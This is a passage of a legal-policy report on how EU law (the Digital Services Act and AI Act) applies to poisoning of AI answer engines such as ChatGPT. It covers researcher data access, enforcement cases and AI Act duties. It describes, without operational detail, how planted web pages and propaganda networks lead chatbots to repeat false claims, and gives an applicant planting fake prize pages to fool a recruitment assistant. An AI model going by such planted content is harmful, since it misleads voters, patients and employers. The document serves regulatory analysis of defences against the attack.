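Testing on this scale requires software that sends the questions and saves the answers, but OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 forbade users to extract output automatically. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of the service, which often includes breaching its safeguards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also prohibit spreading misinformation. The terms do not make clear whether a legitimate research project is allowed. For instance, NewsGuard asks some questions as a propagandist would, which could look like the abuse these rules target.

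The strongest argument for the tester comes from the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, partly over data access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Commission found that a contractual ban on independent access, including scraping (automatically collecting what an interface shows), directly contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers don't need prior permission, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the provision forbids. The service may still block them until they prove that they qualify. Researchers don't need an affiliation or have to live in the EU.

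The Commission also rejected X's argument that research on how bad actors use a service does not concern the service's own risks. This matters for research on poisoning, because the misconduct starts on other people's websites. The decision binds only X, but OpenAI would find it hard to defend a similar ban under the same provision.

Researchers have good reason to prefer their own tests to a provider's tool. According to Verfassungsblog, people who scraped TikTok found that its official research tool left out videos from TikTok itself and from Taylor Swift. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model for developers instead of ChatGPT, but that objection is hard to reconcile with a ban on automated tests of ChatGPT.

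The protection covers only designated services, so a researcher who puts the same questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity has a DSA right to collect answers from only one of them. The DSA also gives no right to copy the websites of the Pravda network. Article 40(12) protects collecting data but not planting pages. If OpenAI banned planted pages without an exception for research, a university that published a harmless invented claim to test whether ChatGPT repeats it would break the rule.

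A researcher whom OpenAI blocks may have to wait for a remedy, because the Commission monitors whether a provider's overall conduct suggests a systematic infringement and does not settle individual disputes over public data.

### Requesting internal data, step by step

Researchers have had a working route to internal data only since late October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. A project must study a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it. For example, it could ask whether planted pages led ChatGPT to give voters in one country false information about voting before an election, and whether OpenAI's source filters reduced the problem. Asking only whether ChatGPT repeats propaganda would be too vague.

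OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request. Under recital 8 of the delegated regulation, it should include data on the risks OpenAI has identified and its measures to address them. The catalogue may therefore be the first public sign of whether OpenAI regards planted pages as a systemic risk, about a year before it has to publish any risk assessment. Researchers can also request data that the catalogue leaves out, and they will probably need to. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described existing catalogues as highly superficial.

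Researchers can apply for vetting directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or through their own country's Digital Services Coordinator, whose initial opinion does not bind the Irish regulator. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, each researcher must show affiliation to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, and the ability to keep the data secure. The application must also disclose the funding, explain why the data and the time frame are necessary, connect the project to systemic risk, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. Public data is often not enough to study poisoning, because ChatGPT shows users only the pages it cites.

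These conditions are harder to meet than they look. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish authority rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team's members worked full time at two Dutch universities but could not prove their affiliation, because their documents were not in one of the Irish authority's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

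The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send OpenAI a reasoned request, a formal demand that specifies the data, the dates and the method of access. It can take longer if it explains why. It then publishes a summary with the topic and a description of the data. People running a manipulation campaign can read this summary, so applicants should describe the campaign in it without listing the sites they suspect.

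Under Article 40(5), OpenAI has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a data request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. According to recital 21 of the delegated regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions of access.

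If OpenAI disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they do not agree, the regulator's decision stands. If OpenAI still withholds the data, the Commission is responsible for enforcement.

The procedure is too slow for a campaign in progress. The Irish regulator would have until about the end of April to decide on an application filed on 4 January 2027, and by then the French presidential election will be over or nearly over. If OpenAI used every step available to it, access could be delayed until around the end of August.

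**Secure access.** The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take copies away. OpenAI or a third party can run the environment. The operator must log who opens what and provide enough computing power for the project, and OpenAI must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. A third party is the better choice for research on OpenAI's own failures, because the operator can see from the logs what the researchers are looking for. Leibniz-HBI's *RIDLOP* (2026) describes an archive with such an environment that GESIS is building for platform data.

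### A model request on poisoning

Suppose a university team wants to study planted pages before a national election in a small member state. It limits its data request to questions about candidates and voting rules, asked in the national language during the twelve weeks around the vote, and to answers for which ChatGPT searched the web. The second limit avoids a dispute about whether the DSA covers answers generated without a search, but the team will miss claims that the model reproduces from its training data.

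| Data requested | Why the team needs it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of every page ChatGPT fetched, by day | Finds planted pages that influenced answers without a citation | A rare address may reveal one person's question |
| Ranking score of each page | Separates weak ranking from a lack of reliable pages | Trade secrets, and help for sellers who want to game the ranking |
| Links shown in the answers | Shows what users could have checked | Few, once separated from the chats |
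| Number of questions by language and week | Turns a rate into a number of affected answers | Very small counts may point to individuals |
| Changes to source filters, with dates | Allows a comparison before and after each change | Shows poisoners how to avoid the filters |

Citations can understate how often ChatGPT fetches planted pages. If it fetched them for 2,400 of 10,000 questions in a week but cited them in only 900 answers, an outside researcher who collected citations would find a rate of 9%, while the actual fetch rate would be 24%. A research team requesting fetch data can protect privacy by asking only for sites that ChatGPT fetched for at least 20 different users, plus any site on the team's own list of suspicious sites.

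OpenAI could give researchers the order of the pages instead of their ranking scores. Researchers could tell from the order, without the formula behind it, whether the problem was a ranking fault or a data void. If planted pages outranked the electoral authority's page on how to vote, the fault would be in the ranking, which OpenAI can correct. In a data void, where reliable pages are scarce or missing, better ranking would not help.

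Çetin and colleagues point out that chatbots have no public equivalent of Google Trends, which shows what people search for. OpenAI can evidently produce such figures. According to Davidson and colleagues, it announced in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, based on a "de-identified analysis of conversations". Monthly counts would preserve more data for small languages than weekly ones. If OpenAI suppressed every count below 20, a topic with 15 Maltese questions a week would be missing from weekly data, but the monthly total of about 65 would still appear.

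If the rate of contact fell from 24% to 6% in the fifth week, a new filter might be the cause, or the operators might have stopped publishing. Knowing when the filter changed would help to show which. An A/B test, which gives different users two versions of a feature at the same time, would be better evidence because both groups would face the same planted pages. Recital 13 of the delegated regulation lists A/B test results and changelogs among the data that researchers can request. The exact list of blocked sites could stay in the secure environment.

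OpenAI may also object that some of this is not "data" under Article 40, which does not define the word. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use the lack of a definition to limit the term to predefined sets of aggregated, anonymous figures. Under that reading, the team would get the question counts and little else. Recital 13 contradicts this narrow reading, because its examples include individual users' exposure to content.

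A more serious problem is that OpenAI may never have stored the ranking scores. The regulator must check whether data is missing and whether the gap is permanent, but the delegated regulation does not clearly require a provider to start recording data for a researcher. The team should ask early which records exist and how long OpenAI keeps them.

### Why chats are harder to share than searches

The model request doesn't include the answers, so the data it covers cannot show how often ChatGPT repeated a planted claim instead of rejecting it. Reading people's chats would show this, but it would seriously invade their privacy. Someone searching for a medicine types a few words, but in a chat the same person may describe a diagnosis, a job and a quarrel with a sister, and the answer may repeat all of it. Deleting the name does not help much, because the other details can identify the person.

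Search data is already difficult to anonymise. Under a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, Google has to share search data with rival search engines. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes how the Commission stopped selecting queries for release by how often they occur and instead based the rules on their length and the entities they mention. According to the article, this is an improvement but still has weaknesses. Applying a length limit to chats would exclude most of the informative ones.

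Data protection law puts conditions on such a request but does not block it. According to recital 30 of the delegated regulation, Article 40(4) of the DSA gives OpenAI a legal basis for handing over the personal data covered by a reasoned request, including sensitive data. The researchers need their own legal basis and must assess the risks to users, often through a data protection impact assessment. They have little specific guidance on chat logs. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) have no chapter on researcher access, even in the final version of September 2026.

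The team can avoid reading most chats by multiplying the rate from its own tests by OpenAI's question counts, although real users may phrase their questions differently. To check this estimate, the team could give OpenAI a list of planted claims and ask it to run software over the real answers and return only totals. The team would then read a few hundred answers in the secure environment, with personal details removed, to see whether the software scored them correctly.

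Volunteers can also donate their own chats, and the GESIS archive accepts donations of platform data in general. But donors are rarely typical users, and their chats may describe other people who did not agree to take part.

### Requests so far

The request closest to this one comes from AlgorithmWatch. On 17 February 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections, it filed an application about chatbots. Article 40(4) was supposed to take effect that day, but the necessary rules were not ready for another 20 months. In October 2025 it applied again, this time about Google's AI Overviews. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch says it wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. It argues that if readers stop visiting news sites, reliable reporting may no longer pay for itself.

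AlgorithmWatch's tests show why outsiders need internal data. Google said it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics, yet in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got them, and several still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. A few weeks later, political summaries had become rarer, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint that AlgorithmWatch and other organisations had sent to the German regulator. A record of changes, like the one in the model request, would show whether it was.

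AlgorithmWatch sent its application to the German regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision because Google's EU base is in Ireland. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access. They were probably mistaken, because AlgorithmWatch's announcements describe only an application and, according to Bruns, Weller said on 16 September that no Article 40(4) request had yet succeeded.

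National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, though some dealt with AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said at the time that the process was improving after a difficult start.

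The public route has produced more results, but outcomes vary widely by company. According to Marsh and Seiling, X approved only 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them. Bruns cites figures showing that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

Until the Irish regulator approves a first request, independent evidence about ChatGPT will have to come from automated tests. OpenAI can make these tests much easier if, before its duties start in January, it publishes how many questions a researcher may send and what proof of eligibility it will accept.

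## Enforcing the duties

Researchers and auditors can show that planted claims reach ChatGPT's answers, but only the Commission can decide that OpenAI has breached its risk duties. By early November 2026, the Commission had fined only X, Temu and AliExpress under the DSA. None of the fines concerned an AI-written answer, although in March 2024 the Commission began asking search engine providers about manipulation of their AI features.

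### From a request to a fine

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but a misleading reply can bring a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also make the request binding under Article 67(3). A company that then misses the deadline risks the same fine, plus penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

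If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings under Article 66, with or without an earlier request. It can then interview staff, carry out inspections and demand access to algorithms. Insiders can also report anonymously through the Commission's whistleblower tool. Their reports could be useful against an answer engine, since people outside the company can't see which pages reach the model.

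The Commission then issues preliminary findings, in which it sets out what it believes the company did wrong. The company can read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The company can also offer commitments during proceedings. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and that part of the case ends without a finding of breach. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to end the breach and can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

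Fines, unlike the yearly supervisory fee, depend on turnover, not profit. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 1.2 billion euros for a breach and 200 million for misleading the Commission, even if it made no profit.

Besides paying any fine, a company that has breached one of the extra duties must propose an action plan to fix the problem. The European Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October 2026, five months after the fine, according to the list it updated on 6 November.

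### What the Commission would have to prove

A false answer can be evidence of a breach of Articles 34 and 35 but is not itself a breach, because those articles concern a provider's assessment and its measures. To establish a breach, the Commission would have to prove that OpenAI's assessment was missing or poor, or that its measures were inadequate. To impose a fine, it would also have to show that OpenAI acted intentionally or negligently. It would not have to prove that a planted claim changed anyone's vote.

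The European Commission published its closest parallel to a case on AI answer manipulation on 3 December 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. In both situations, outsiders produce the deceptive material and the company's systems deliver it. The Commission mentions millions of scam ads but bases its case on Meta's conduct.

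The first accusation is that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and overlooked tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. The second is that Meta's measures were weak, and that it did not adapt them to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, although the risk had remained largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments.

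The Commission could easily make the first accusation against OpenAI. Poisoners also have familiar tactics, such as networks of copied sites, invented institutes and pages on topics that reliable outlets have not covered. NewsGuard, GDI and others have published tests of these tactics, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The Commission tells Meta to use the "best available evidence and scientific information" on scammers' tactics, and it could expect the same of OpenAI.

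Proving that OpenAI's measures were inadequate would be harder than proving the same of Meta. Meta sells the ads and can check who is paying, while OpenAI usually has no contract with the owner of a planted page. Verifying the identity of every website owner would not be proportionate, so the Commission would have to point to a more practical measure that OpenAI failed to take. A first-year provider also has no series of past assessments that could show it ignored a known problem.

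| What the Commission finds | Probable result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessment ignores planted pages | Breach of Article 34, even if no campaign has succeeded |
| OpenAI assessed the risk from English tests alone | Possible breach of Article 34, since campaigns in other languages are foreseeable |
| OpenAI knew of a network but left its sites in the search results for months | Probable breach of Article 35 |
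| OpenAI assessed the risk well and reacted sensibly, but a new campaign got through | Probably no breach |

In the last case, users would have received false answers, but nobody would have broken the DSA, except perhaps a host or platform that carried illegal material.

### Questions to Bing and Google

On 14 March 2024, three months before the European Parliament elections, the Commission sent requests about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, asking how they dealt with hallucinations, deepfakes and automated manipulation that can mislead voters. According to Pinsent Masons (2024), the two search engines had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April to answer the rest. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* lists Articles 34 and 35 as the legal basis.

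Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May, the Commission used Article 67(3) to demand internal documents and data that Microsoft had not disclosed. *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2024) states that officials suspected Bing of breaching the Act over risks linked to generative AI. A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews that the company had been "fully cooperating" and had taken measures, including election tools.

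The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 shows more information requests to both search engines in autumn 2025, but no formal proceedings against either. The Commission may have found the answers satisfactory, or it may have put its staff on other cases. It does not have to announce the result of a request and has not done so here, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's safeguards met the legal standard.

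The request may still have had some effect, since Microsoft apparently began blocking election questions in Copilot in the month of the binding demand. But the approaching election could also explain the timing, and the block had largely lapsed in English within three months.

Complaints about Google's AI Overviews have produced even less public information. AlgorithmWatch and other organisations complained to the German regulator in 2025. Article 53 gives users, and organisations acting for them, the right to complain to a national coordinator. However, a coordinator that suspects a breach of the risk duties can only ask the Commission to look into it. Germany's coordinator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year, according to PPC Land. The Commission was reviewing AI Overviews in August 2025 but had announced no proceedings over them by 6 November 2026.

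### TikTok and the Romanian election

The Commission has opened one case on election manipulation under the same provisions that would apply to a poisoning case. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Romanian authorities then sent the Commission documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified partly by bots. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election in December.

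On 5 December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections, and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) cites Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). The Commission is examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and its recommender systems, in particular the risks from "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service". It also suspects that TikTok paid too little attention to the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections.

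A case against OpenAI over a campaign in Estonian or Maltese could rest on the same three provisions. However, the alleged manipulation in Romania took place on TikTok itself (see Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). In a 2025 report, TikTok described a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments. A decision against TikTok would therefore not settle whether planting pages on other people's websites counts as manipulating a service.

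The case was still open in October 2026, according to Hodea's *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said investigators were also using evidence from elections in other member states. He explained that the Commission had to check the Romanian allegations before opening a case, and that it aimed to protect the vote without favouring any candidate.

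### X and Grok

The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) lists three breaches: the deceptive design of the paid blue checkmark, a poor advertising repository and the failure to give researchers access to public data. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

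In the decision, the Commission explains what data access requires, which matters for research on answer engines, but says little about how it would prove a systemic risk. Officials can check fairly directly whether an advertising repository works, but they need more evidence to judge whether measures against manipulation are good enough. In January 2026, the Commission extended the part of the same investigation that concerns risks from X's recommender systems.

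On 26 January 2026 the Commission also opened a case on Grok, the assistant built into X. Users had asked it to alter photos of real people, including children, to undress them. Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to assess and mitigate the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and send the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying the new functions.

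The second duty is simpler to enforce, because investigators can compare the date of an assessment with the date of a launch. It will also apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. If OpenAI lets ChatGPT read a new type of source, such as live social media posts, and sends no assessment beforehand, the Commission could act without measuring how many planted claims appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

Grok also writes text, and X uses it to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). A planted claim could reach users this way. But the harms the Commission lists in the new case are illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to well-being, so a decision may not deal with false answers. The list of 6 November shows no preliminary findings. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they can't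 enforce the rules on child abuse images.

### Courts on designation

Companies can also fight the Commission in court, first over whether the extra duties apply to them. By September 2024, five platforms had challenged their designations, according to Cullen International (2024). The EU's General Court has ruled against two of them.

The General Court dismissed Zalando's case on 3 September 2025. Zalando wanted to count only users who had seen other traders' offers, not everyone who visited its shop. It could not show which users those were, so the court allowed the Commission to count everyone. The judgment concerned a platform, but it gives the Commission an argument for counting both people who searched and people who only chatted if an assistant's provider can't separate them.

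Amazon argued that the duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. On 19 November 2025 the court accepted that the duties restrict this freedom but found the restriction justified. Legislators were entitled to conclude that marketplaces with more than 45 million users can pose systemic risks. OpenAI would therefore gain little by arguing that ChatGPT is safer than other designated services.

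OpenAI's deadline to challenge its designation has passed, and no challenge is publicly known. Under settled EU case law, a company that clearly could have challenged a decision in time normally cannot attack it later, such as when appealing a fine. If OpenAI filed nothing, it has probably lost the chance to argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine. It could still argue that the duties do not cover answers written without a search, and an appeal against a fine might be the first time a court considers that question.

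Court cases need not delay enforcement. EU DisinfoLab reports that three legal challenges to X's fine reached the EU courts on 16 February 2026, one of them apparently from Elon Musk personally. A challenge suspends a decision only if the court orders it. In July 2026, while the litigation was pending, the Commission accepted X's action plan for correcting the breaches.

### Campaigns that last weeks

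The DSA sets no deadline for ending proceedings, and the cases so far have taken far longer than a typical campaign.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Articles | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | 18 December 2023 | 25, 39 and 40(12) | Fined €120 million after almost 24 months |
| Meta, scam ads | April 2024 | 34 and 35 | Preliminary findings after 31 months |
| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 34 | Fined €200 million after 19 months |
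| TikTok, elections | 17 December 2024 | 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) | Open after almost 24 months |
| Grok in X | 26 January 2026 | 34 and 35 | Open after ten months |

If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI on 4 January 2027 and worked as fast as it did against Temu, it would reach a decision in August 2028, about 16 months after the French presidential election.

The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures under Article 70 during proceedings if users face an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. It has come close to doing so once. On 22 April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a rewards scheme in the TikTok Lite app. Two days later TikTok suspended the scheme itself, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission's list of 6 November records no interim order against any company.

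TikTok could withdraw a rewards scheme without affecting the rest of its service. A manipulated answer engine has no separate feature to switch off, so an interim order would need a narrower target. For example, the Commission could require OpenAI to have ChatGPT refer users with questions about voting procedures to the electoral authority until the company had assessed the risk. The Commission would first need evidence of a probable breach, and a few saved answers repeating a planted claim would not be enough.

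An early retention order might be more useful. The order to TikTok came 11 days after the first round and covered elections up to the end of March 2025. ChatGPT's answers and the pages behind them can change within hours, so an order in the first days of a suspected campaign could preserve any records OpenAI had made of which pages the system fetched.

Romanian politicians have criticised the Commission for acting too slowly. In January 2026 the MEP Dan Barna complained that it was still collecting data about the 2024 election, and called for "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had defended its record as "swift and decisive action", citing information requests, retention orders and talks with companies as well as formal cases (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*).

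DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) called it premature to say that the DSA had failed in Romania, because the enforcement system was still getting up to speed and nobody could know whether stronger measures would have changed the result. That argument was reasonable a month after the election but is weaker two years later. A slow decision can still help with future campaigns, however, if it makes other providers improve their assessments. For instance, OpenAI can learn from the Meta findings what the Commission expects a provider to know about deceptive tactics, weeks before OpenAI's own first assessment is due.

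National courts can sometimes act faster than the Commission. In early 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to data for its research on Hungary's elections, according to EU DisinfoLab. Researchers blocked by OpenAI could try the same route, but the court ruled only on access to data, not on whether X had managed its risks.

### Pressure from the United States

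OpenAI is an American company, and the US government has opposed DSA enforcement. The government has sanctioned EU citizens involved in enforcing the Act, and a committee of the European Parliament discussed the sanctions on 25 February 2026. Clare Melford, a co-founder of GDI, is under a US travel ban. GDI produced some of the most useful tests of how chatbots handle poorly covered topics, so the sanctions affect people whose evidence the Commission might need. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German organisation HateAid, another target, told the committee that enforcement depends on evidence from researchers and civil society. Members from several political groups criticised the Commission for not responding more strongly.

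The US House Judiciary Committee published a report days before the Commission announced preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*.

It is hard to tell whether the pressure has slowed the Commission. The two fines larger than X's went to Temu and AliExpress, both marketplaces with Chinese roots, and no American company had received a fine over systemic risks by early November 2026. But the amounts are a poor measure of the pressure's effect, because X's breaches concerned design and transparency while Temu's concerned its risk assessment. Ten months without preliminary findings on Grok is also not unusual, since the Commission took seven months to reach them in its first X case, nine in the Temu case and 15 in the AliExpress case.

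Supporters of the process see signs of independence. *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, called the fine proof that the law can be enforced "despite political pressure". The Commission has since issued three sets of preliminary findings against Meta's services, the latest on scam ads.

A case about election propaganda in ChatGPT would be the most likely to draw accusations of censorship, because the Commission would be judging how an American company handles political claims. A case about fake clinics or false voting dates would be easier to defend, because the Commission could show the harm without judging anyone's opinions.

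## Using the AI Act for what the Digital Services Act leaves out

The DSA's risk duties do not apply to small assistants or to a retailer's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, and on the narrow reading they also leave out the answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies regardless of how many users a system has, and some of its duties concern the model itself, which may be built into hundreds of products. But only one of its articles mentions data poisoning, and that article does not apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

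*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the Commission more power over AI in very large services. The duties that could matter for poisoning now start on these dates.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53: document the model and its training data | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
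| Article 55: assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same dates |
| Article 50: tell people they are dealing with AI, and label some content | Providers and professional users of AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2): mark generated content | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
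| Article 15: resist data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

### Records of the training data

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (arithmetic calculations). The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product to others. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the rules by offering a model only through ChatGPT.

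Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and filtered it, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources. An investigator who suspects that ChatGPT learned a planted claim in training would need this information. But Article 53 requires only a description of the filtering and sets no standard for it, so a provider that never looked for propaganda networks could record that fact and still comply.

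The provider must also publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's July 2025 template for it asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. The Pravda network's roughly 150 sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, an average of 24,000 each. If a developer had scraped these sites in full, many would probably be on the list, but a heat pump manufacturer's forty websites with five pages each would not be.

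### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the European Commission is reviewing. Çetin and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded that threshold.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in the DSA. The Act's definition, which *Article 55* repeats, requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, say, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Poisoning can easily cause such harm, but the risk is hard to call "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because small and old models repeat planted pages too, and a more capable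 model may even be better at spotting them.

Recital 110 supports the opposing view because, as Çetin and colleagues report, it counts foreseeable harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks. But a recital cannot remove a condition from a definition, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that its Article 55 assessment may leave out poisoning. It does not have that argument under Article 34 of the DSA. The AI Act also measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. Çetin and colleagues mention a warning that older models could therefore stop qualifying while many people still use them.

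**Adversarial testing.** Providers must attack their own models to find and reduce systemic risks, and must document the results. So whether they must test for planted pages also depends on the definition of systemic risk. Testing the model alone would not show how often the search system finds such pages.

The AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, which the DSA's risk rules lack. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a cancer patient died after abandoning chemotherapy because ChatGPT recommended a fake clinic, OpenAI would probably have to report it. Losing five hundred euros on a bad heat pump would not count. A false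 voting date is harder to classify because it is unclear whose legal obligation the answer would breach. OpenAI can also report only the harm it learns of, and few families would know to tell the company.

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. In recital 115, the European Union (2024) mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised access and cyberattacks, and recommends securing servers and data sets. The duty would clearly apply if someone broke into OpenAI's storage and altered the training text. It probably does not cover someone who poisons the training data by publishing a page and waiting for the crawler to collect it, because that involves no break-in.

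### "Harmful manipulation" in the Code of Practice

The AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a European standard exists (European Union, 2024). Independent experts drafted this code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

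Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The last covers models that enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or very powerful people through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The chapter highlights the risks of long conversations and of influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

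The description does not specify who does the manipulating, so it could cover outsiders. It fits best when a poisoner asks a model to write the planted pages, since the model then supplies the persuasion. It fits less well when ChatGPT repeats those pages to its users. This involves deception, a large audience and hidden influence, but ChatGPT contributes its reach and reputation rather than any skill at persuading. The usual test for this risk measures how far a model can shift test subjects' opinions in conversation. It wouldn't detect the problem either, because the result would be much the same whether or not the training data contained the Pravda network's pages.

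Signatories must look for other systemic risks in broad areas such as public health and fundamental rights. Çetin and colleagues point out that the Code mentions a model's tendency to produce misinformation only as a characteristic that can contribute to a risk, not as a risk category of its own. They consider it uncertain whether providers will assess it. A company could probably defend a reading of the Code that leaves out planted pages, but it could also choose to include them under harmful manipulation.

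### Data poisoning and high-risk systems

Article 15(5) has the clearest wording. It requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make the model err. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

Only high-risk systems have to meet these requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of systems for deciding university admissions. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but the provider specifies the intended purpose, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT for influencing votes.

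A recruitment assistant that looks up applicants on the web would be high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose an applicant plants pages about prizes that do not exist, and the assistant fetches them. The pages are input data, because the Act's definition includes data that a system acquires directly. The provider might reply that the model made no mistake, since it summarised the pages accurately. But the Act's general rule about outsiders altering outputs is not limited to model mistakes, and a system that relies on any page with the applicant's name on it arguably has a vulnerability.

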